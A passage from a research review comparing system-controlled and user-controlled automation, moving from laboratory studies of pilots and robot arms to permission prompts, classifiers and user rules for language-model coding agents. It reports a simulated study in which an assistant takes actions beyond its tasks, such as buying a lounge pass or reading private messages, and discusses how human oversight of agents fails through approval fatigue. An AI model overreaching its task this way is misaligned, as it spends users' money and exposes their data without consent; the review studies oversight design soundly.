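The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Kaber and Riley found an advantage for orders during manual control, while Clamann found an advantage for suggestions during automation. Accepting a suggestion may help people work with the automation that follows, and having nothing to decide may help them concentrate on manual work. But if only one result is right, it is more likely to be Clamann's, because each of Clamann's 40 participants tried both arrangements. Differences in skill between people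 therefore matter less than they do in a comparison between two groups of three.

Hancock (2007), in *On the Process of Automation Transition in Multitask Human-Machine System*, divided the choice more finely with 32 experienced pilots. They did tracking, monitoring and fuel management together, and the tracking could become automatic in four ways:

1. The system started the automation.
2. The system started it unless the pilot vetoed it.
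3. The system proposed it and waited for the pilot's approval.
4. The pilot started it.

These steps are close to Oppermann's scale from full system control to full user control. The first step affected tracking differently from the other three, and pilots were more tired when the system started the automation. Hancock concludes that multitasking is more demanding when the system controls the choice. The important difference for tracking seems to have been whether pilots had any say, and a veto may be enough to give them one. A veto also requires no action from a pilot who agrees with the system.

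Hancock's conclusion goes against Bailey's finding that having the choice made the work harder. Some of the difference may come from who the participants were. Experienced pilots probably know when they want tracking automated and are used to managing an autopilot, while the students had learned the tasks that day.

### Sharing a workbench with a robot

In a more recent comparison, *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025) had participants assemble a simple gearbox with a real robot arm that held and placed the parts. They recruited 31 people and analysed 27, excluding four because of a check on whether participants had understood how the robot's speed worked.

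Everyone built four gearboxes with the robot, and the groups differed only in how its speed was set. For six people the speed was adaptive. A camera tracked their head and hands, and the robot ran at full speed when they were more than 75 centimetres away, slowed as they came closer and stopped at 25 centimetres. For 11 people the speed was adaptable, and they could press buttons to set it to 30%, 65% or 100% of full speed. For the other ten it stayed at 65%.

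| | Fixed speed | Adaptive | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to make decisions (1–5) | 1.17 | 2.22 | 2.45 |
| Feeling that the work suits them (1–6) | 1.67 | 3.33 | 2.62 |
| Absorption in the task (1–11) | 4.68 | 8.46 | 6.91 |
| Demands of the task (1–7) | 1.70 | 1.83 | 2.52 |
| Robot's time per gearbox (seconds) | 446 | 320 | 381 |

The adaptive group felt more absorbed and thought the work suited them better, while the adaptable group reported slightly more freedom and higher demands. None of these differences between the two groups was significant, though with six people in one group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. On each rating, the significant differences were between one of these groups and the fixed-speed group.

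The two schemes differed significantly only in time, and the design of the experiment largely produced that difference. The researchers timed the robot's movements, and the adaptive robot sped up automatically whenever the person stood back. The adaptable robot started at 65% speed and sped up only if the person told it to. People changed the speed only about once on average. Berretta and colleagues warn against reading the times as a measure of who works better. A fixed speed of 100%, for example, would have made the fixed-speed robot faster too.

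Even the extra demands of adaptable control are hard to count as a drawback here. The scale ran from "too low" to "too high", with 4 meaning "exactly right". All three groups found the work too easy, but the adaptable group came closest to finding it right. The gap between the groups also tended to close by the fourth gearbox. Berretta and colleagues suggest that having a little more to decide may be good for people in undemanding jobs, but that the extra load could be a serious problem in a cockpit.

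They conclude that their findings don't consistently favour either scheme. Both schemes were better than a fixed speed in some respects, so their evidence for letting the robot's speed vary is stronger than the evidence about who should vary it.

### What the reviews can and cannot settle

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it could in principle overcome the small samples. Johnson's covers work from 2000 to 2025 and includes 35 studies, screened from 280 records. It reports results in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning an improvement.

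| Outcome | Improvement (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than the others |

The standard deviation on the workload questionnaire that Bailey and colleagues used was about 15 points, so the average improvement of 0.50 standard deviations would be about seven or eight points. That is half the gap between their EEG and button groups.

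These numbers don't compare adaptive with adaptable automation. Johnson counted a system as adaptive if either the system or the user could switch the level of automation, and compared all such systems with manual work or fixed automation. The study classifies experiments by who had authority over the switching, but it gives no separate estimates for system and user control. The numbers support flexible automation over fixed automation, but they don't show who should control the switching.

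There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The reference list has 22 entries, too few to cover all 35 studies, so readers can't check which experiments went into the averages. Johnson also cites the 2012 experiment by Sauer and colleagues as a case in which adaptive and non-adaptive automation performed similarly, but that experiment had only two adaptive groups and an adaptable one, with no fixed automation group.

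Johnson reports that the gains depended on which cue the system responded to. They were largest for the operator's state, smaller for events, and smallest and least consistent for performance. Johnson gives no figures for this ranking, though the low place of performance-based cues fits Sauer's results. The paper recommends a mixed arrangement in which the system can start a shift but the person can quickly override it.

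Saghafian and colleagues reviewed 14 articles without pooling their results, six of them about driving and five about aerospace, and found conflicting results on whether adaptive or adaptable automation works better. In a 2013 experiment by Sauer and colleagues, performance was better when the system controlled the automation, but people who controlled it themselves had a lower workload, better awareness and more trust. In a 2018 study by Park and colleagues, adaptive automation led to significantly better performance and also a lower workload, measured both by questionnaire and objectively. In a 2017 study, Chen and colleagues found that neither scheme could achieve the best performance while preserving awareness.

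Saghafian and colleagues also found that researchers use the terms inconsistently. Some call user-controlled automation adaptable, while others count it as a form of adaptive automation. The 60-person noise experiment, for instance, described its three kinds of user choice as control of adaptive automation. A claim that "adaptive automation reduces workload" may therefore rest partly on studies in which people made every decision themselves.

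### Which results recur

Several experiments found no dependable performance advantage for either scheme. Bailey and colleagues found no significant difference between their EEG and button groups on any task, Sauer and colleagues found no clear winner in 2012, and the robot experiment found a difference only in a time measure that depended largely on the robot's settings. Park's study is an exception. Most of these experiments were too small to rule out a modest advantage either way, so the safest reading is that any general difference is smaller than the effect of the particular task, cue and controls.

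People who can choose the level of automation also tend to use that control sparingly. Bailey's students automated the tracking about 7% of the time, and people with the adjustable robot changed its speed about once. Saghafian and colleagues report the same reluctance in Sauer's experiments, where operators preferred low to intermediate levels of automation. The noise experiment suggests that people ask for more help when conditions are bad enough, but designers shouldn't assume that users will often adjust the level. The starting setting therefore matters a great deal, as it did for the robot that started at 65%.

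The results on workload conflict, perhaps because deciding when to shift is hard work mainly for people who are still learning the job. The extra load of deciding was largest for Bailey's students, after 20 minutes of practice. It was small in the robot experiment and tended to shrink as people built more gearboxes. It did not appear among Sauer's participants after three hours of training, or among Hancock's experienced pilots. None of these experiments varied the amount of practice to test this explanation, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

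People also seem to feel more confident and freer in their work when they have control. Sauer's adaptable group was more confident than both adaptive groups, and people who could set the robot's speed felt freer than those whose robot moved at a fixed speed. But people with the adaptive robot felt almost as free as those who could set the speed. Berretta and colleagues suggest that people who understood how the adaptive robot responded could control it indirectly, by moving closer or further away.

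The remaining results rest on one experiment each:

- Switching by EEG helped people who tend to trust automation to remember their instruments (Bailey and colleagues).
- Orders to shift led to better manual work than suggestions did (Kaber and Riley, with six people).
- Suggestions led to better work during automation than orders did (Clamann).
- Automation that responded to people's performance left them more tired and anxious than the alternatives (Sauer and colleagues in 2012). Johnson's ranking of cues points the same way on benefits, but may draw on the same experiment.

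## Which of these findings apply to the settings of language-model agents

Those experiments shifted control of a joystick, a simulated plant or a robot arm. Applying their results to agents requires knowing which of an agent's settings let the user decide when control shifts and which leave that decision to the software.

### Which settings are adaptable and which are adaptive

Permission modes and user-written rules that allow or forbid certain commands are adaptable automation. When a model decides whether to involve the user, the automation is adaptive.

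| Setting | Who decides when the user gets involved | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | The user, at any time | Adaptable |
| Allow, ask and deny rules | The user, in advance | Adaptable |
| "Don't ask again" on a permission prompt | The user, during the work | Adaptable |
| Reviewer that may ask the user, as in Kiro | The software, for each action | Adaptive |
| Return to prompts after repeated blocks, as in Claude Code | The software | Adaptive |
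| Clarifying question | The model | Adaptive |

Claude Code's permission classifier is a borderline case. It makes decisions that the user would otherwise make but, unlike Kiro's reviewer, it can't return a decision to the user.

Current products combine adaptable and adaptive automation. A programmer chooses to switch on auto mode, and the system then adjusts how much it does on its own, much as LookOut's users set the thresholds that the program applied to each message.

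A setting's name doesn't always show whether the user or the software decides. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot had three settings for each connected tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval" it sometimes acted without asking, for example by creating an email draft. Users who chose that setting seemed to have kept the decision, but the software was making part of it. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could give a session access to a folder but found no way in the app to take it back, so that control is adaptable in one direction only.

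### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by what they leave for the user to do. Its example is a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the request | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports | Controls everything |
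| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent agree a plan and divide the work | Can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which topics to explore further | Can pause it, comment and ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, and asks only for such things as a password or a yes to the report's format | Can approve, refuse, and list in advance what needs approval |
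| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Can read the log or switch the agent off |

The levels describe how much the user takes part. Feng and colleagues treat the choice of level as a design decision for the developer, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can work at a low level if it has to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can work alone on a simple task. They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then add a little more help from a user each round until it succeeded often enough.

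Adaptable and adaptive automation can both occur within one level. Control is adaptable if the approver lists in advance which actions need approval, and adaptive if the agent judges for itself which actions are serious enough to ask about. Feng and colleagues list that judgement as an open problem at level 4, along with approvers who say yes to everything.

In Claude Code, changing the permission mode changes the user's role. Plan mode makes the user roughly a consultant. The mode that bypasses permissions makes them almost an observer, though they can still interrupt. Manual mode doesn't fit any level well, since the agent plans the work, as at levels 3 and 4, but can do little without approval, as at level 1. Users therefore make a choice during the work that the framework assigns to the developer.

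### How agents differ from the laboratory tasks

Bailey's students steered continuously and could correct an error a moment later, whereas agents take separate actions, some of which can't be undone. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified nearly a million tool calls and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. If such actions were spread evenly, a task with 200 tool calls would have about an 80% chance of including at least one.

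The laboratory operators had also trained for the task and were watching it, whereas an agent's user may be away and unable to spot trouble as it happens and step in. Half of Claude Code's turns (stretches of work between stops) last less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

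The triggers also differ. Most of the adaptive systems in the experiments responded to the operator's brain activity or performance, while permission gates respond to properties of the action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because such a write could change their own permission settings. Of the experimental systems, Sauer's event-based automation is the most similar to this gate.

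Finally, when control shifted to a person in the laboratory, they got a stretch of work to do by hand, whereas a permission prompt gives them one decision about an action that the agent will carry out. Results about the difficulty of taking over manual steering therefore have no close counterpart for language-model agents, but results about deciding and supervising may.

### A direct comparison

Researchers who study agents' autonomy usually set its level themselves. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) turned the five user roles into instructions for agents that run a simulated supply chain. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) gave people an agent that sent messages on its own, one that consulted them about privacy risks, or one with no autonomy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems that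 performed better when a person could steer them than when they ran on their own. These papers compare levels of autonomy without comparing ways to choose the level.

The closest thing to a direct test of user-set against system-set control comes from Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In this experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven went beyond the tasks, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants worked in three groups:

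- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had a model review the actions. It let eight through and asked them about the other ten, including all seven that went too far.
- 35 people first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The software then applied the rules.

The written rules are adaptable control, and the reviewing model is adaptive.

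| | Approve everything | Model reviews | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved, when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least, about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved everything and about 14 points less than the group with the model. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the 20-point difference was statistically significant.

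The rules let few overreaching actions through on their own. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. People who chose "never" saw no prompts for those actions, so the approval rates of the three groups aren't strictly comparable. But participants with rules approved 54% of all 245 overreaching actions in their group at a prompt, still a larger share than in the other groups. Yan did not collect people's reasons, but perhaps those who had written rules felt they had already been careful enough.

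"Overreach" here means anything outside the original request, and some of it was welcome. All 31 rule-writers prompted about calling the airport to confirm a flight said yes. Someone who reads "add $12 travel insurance" and agrees has authorised it, so a lower blocking rate doesn't always mean more harm. No real money or messages were at stake. Of the 35 rule-writers, 19 were recruited in a later round that put everyone in that group, but the gap was even larger among the 16 from the original random assignment.

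### The work of choosing a setting

Bailey's students reported a higher workload when they had to decide for themselves when to automate. This finding is unsupported for agents. Yan's rule-writers didn't rate their effort reliably higher than the other groups did, and they spent no more time on permissions than the people who approved everything, even counting the time to write the rules. This is probably because people write a rule once, whereas the students had to keep watching for the right moment to press a key.

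Removing easy prompts reduces people's effort by less than it reduces the number of prompts, because much of the remaining work is in the hard decisions. The reviewing model cut the number of prompts by 44% but the time spent on them by only 16%, since the ten that remained took 12 seconds each, compared with 8 seconds when people approved everything.

Claude Code users' settings could be read as evidence that choosing is a burden. About half of those who use the command-line version have written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a program such as Python, which in effect allows any command. Nearly all the rule-writers have therefore let the agent run any code if those are shares of all users, or about half if they are shares of rule-writers. Also, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't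 ask again" for shell commands.

People may make these broad choices because finer ones are tedious, because they trust the agent, or because they are tired of prompts. The interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) suggest that prompts are the main reason. One software practitioner complained of having to click something every ten seconds, and another said they could not possibly get through all the requests they received. But 22.4% of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time, so deciding isn't the problem for a sizeable minority.

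### What experienced users do with their control

In Sauer's 2012 experiment, people who could adjust the automation themselves managed the system more actively than people whose automation adapted by itself. The best evidence on whether users of agents do the same is Anthropic's field study, published in February 2026, which used sessions from late 2025 and early 2026.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This moves their effort towards real-time monitoring, one of four kinds of oversight in *Human oversight of agentic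 systems in practice* (2026), along with setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent and reviewing the results.

The numbers have other possible explanations. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so new users were approving actions partly because they hadn't changed the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The increase in interruptions could also be partly an effect of counting, because someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who approves everything automatically can only interrupt. And people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

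Inside Anthropic, by contrast, the average number of times employees stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. For use of its models through its public interface, Anthropic estimates that people had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. It suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. The model that made these estimates sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

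Salerno's survey also suggests that people stay active when they use agents. Of the respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. But 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the true share may be higher because some people may not admit it.

People who actively check an agent's work can still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents whose work could contain defects that produced no visible error. They ran tests and looked at the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

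The evidence therefore partly supports the finding. Many people who control an agent's settings manage it actively, but nobody has shown that they do so more than people with an adaptive gate. Anthropic's data predate auto mode, so they can't be used to compare the two groups.

### Interruptions that the software starts

Hancock's pilots were more tired when the system started the automation, and Sauer's participants were more tired and anxious when it responded to their performance. The closest equivalent in Claude Code is the agent stopping of its own accord. It asked for clarification more often on harder tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had a model sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

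| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
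| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly half of the agent's stops (48%) were about what the user wanted, and only 11% were requests for approval. In almost a third of interruptions (right-hand columns), the user was supplying information that the agent lacked, which suggests that it should sometimes have asked sooner. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may also ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

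None of this measures whether the stops tired anyone. Salerno's interviewees complained about the number of prompts, not about who started them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people supervising agents that operate websites, did find more mental effort, narrower attention and a weaker sense of control, but these effects came largely from a screen that split people's attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions. Participants were also frustrated when the agent picked among several good options without consulting them, so in those cases they wanted more interruptions.

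Agents' prompts may also cause less strain than the automation in Sauer's experiment. Automation that takes over when a person's performance drops can seem like a criticism of that person, whereas a prompt triggered by a risky deletion is about the agent's action. This reasoning wouldn't apply to an agent that adapted to how well people reviewed its work. The finding has not been tested with agents. A proper test would measure fatigue over a working day, with the same number of prompts in each group.

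### Which scheme gets better results

The laboratory experiments found no dependable performance advantage for either scheme. The evidence from agents so far agrees when it comes to getting the work done. Required actions went through at high rates in all three of Yan's groups, including 94% for people who approved everything and 97% for those with the reviewing model, though Yan didn't design the study to show that the groups were equal. Anthropic reports that auto mode's users in companies complete about 25% more pull requests than others. But those users chose auto mode and may already have been more productive, and the number of pull requests is a poor measure of their quality.

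Asking people appears to stop fewer bad actions than blocking them automatically. Yan's reviewing model flagged all seven overreaching actions, along with three of the 11 actions that the tasks required. If it had blocked everything it flagged, as Claude Code's classifier does, it would have stopped all ten. Because it asked people instead, 46% of the overreach went ahead. In Anthropic's trial with testers, the classifier also stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

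Both results suggest that software that can refuse an action by itself catches more than software that refers doubtful actions to a person. Whether the user or the system sets the level of control may matter less than whether a person makes the final decision on routine cases. In the laboratory studies, nobody had to judge whether an action was authorised. The two results also come from studies that used different measures. People stopped about 60% of the overreach in Yan's study when every action was plainly worded and needed their approval, and 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial.

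### Letting the system adapt within the user's limits

If people are poor at answering prompts and software can misjudge what they have agreed to, one compromise is to let the user set limits and the system decide how often to ask within them. Claude Code already works partly like this. Its deny rules block actions in every permission mode, including the one that bypasses permissions, and in auto mode the classifier handles most of the remaining actions.

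*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that a developer can tell never to write to the production settings. Ordinary code enforces this rule, rather than the language model. For everything else, a small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change, how much it could affect and how the developer has responded to similar ones. Actions that score above 0.9 go ahead without notifying the developer. Those between 0.2 and 0.9 go ahead but appear in a summary for later review, and the agent asks about anything lower. Three refusals in one part of the code make the agent more cautious there, and five approvals make it less so. The developer can see what it has learned and withdraw trust from one area without resetting the rest.

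Hedwig's designers, Shukla and colleagues, tested it against Claude Code on 11 file changes. A separate model judged that four of the changes needed a question for an invented cautious developer. Hedwig asked six questions and covered all four changes. Claude Code, which had the same preferences in an instruction file, asked two, not counting its ordinary permission prompts, and missed two changes that the file told it to raise. For an invented permissive developer, no questions were needed, but Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none. Each condition ran once, with made-up decisions and no real users, and the designers describe the test as illustrative.

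People seem to want an arrangement of this kind. In Shukla's survey of 21 engineers, 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected came up. Participants in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026) used a tool that gives learners feedback on how they work with AI. Most wanted the tool to adapt to their expertise automatically, but wanted to control how it adapted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues for a similar division of work in setting permissions. A model would draft the rules, and the user would edit them and keep the final say, since editing a draft takes less work than writing from scratch.

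A serious objection is that a system can misread approvals. Hedwig takes an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wants fewer questions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts on average, so a system using that threshold would ask the typical user less often. Yet when a dangerous command appeared in Anthropic's trial, most testers approved it. If people approve out of fatigue, the agent would learn to skip questions they were already answering badly. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

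Limits also work only if the software recognises what they cover. Yan separately tested a model that sorts tools by the kind of consequence they have, so that a rule like "never delete anything" can apply to tools with different names. The model missed 14% of the tools that such a rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Five of ten difficult tools got different labels from one run to the next. Rules about exact commands or folders avoid this problem, but the user has to know which ones matter.

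Users may not set useful limits. Yan's participants left 81% of their rules at "ask", which decides nothing in advance. For private information, "never" would have blocked both overreaching actions without stopping any required one, but only 10 of 35 people chose it, and they couldn't have known beforehand that it would work. An older laboratory study suggests that people are also imperfect judges of how much control they need. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018), students picked out short flashes and tones with the help of a machine that was right 90% of the time. Students who chose their own level of automation did worse than those who were assigned one. As in Bailey's work, the comparison is between two experiments.

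Users should be able to change the limits, whoever sets them. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 permission systems they reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others learned from users' choices but gave them no way to prevent or undo this learning.

Yan suggests some ways to make users' limits more useful. Before someone chooses "ask", the software could show examples of the prompts they would get. If a user keeps approving messages to one person, it could propose a rule for that recipient only and keep asking about new ones. Before a reversible action, it could count down and then go ahead unless the user objects. This resembles the veto that some of Hancock's pilots had over the automation. Nobody has reported a test of such a countdown with agents. For example, a coding agent might announce that in one minute it will delete thirty merged branches,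 and keep a copy of each in case the programmer is away.
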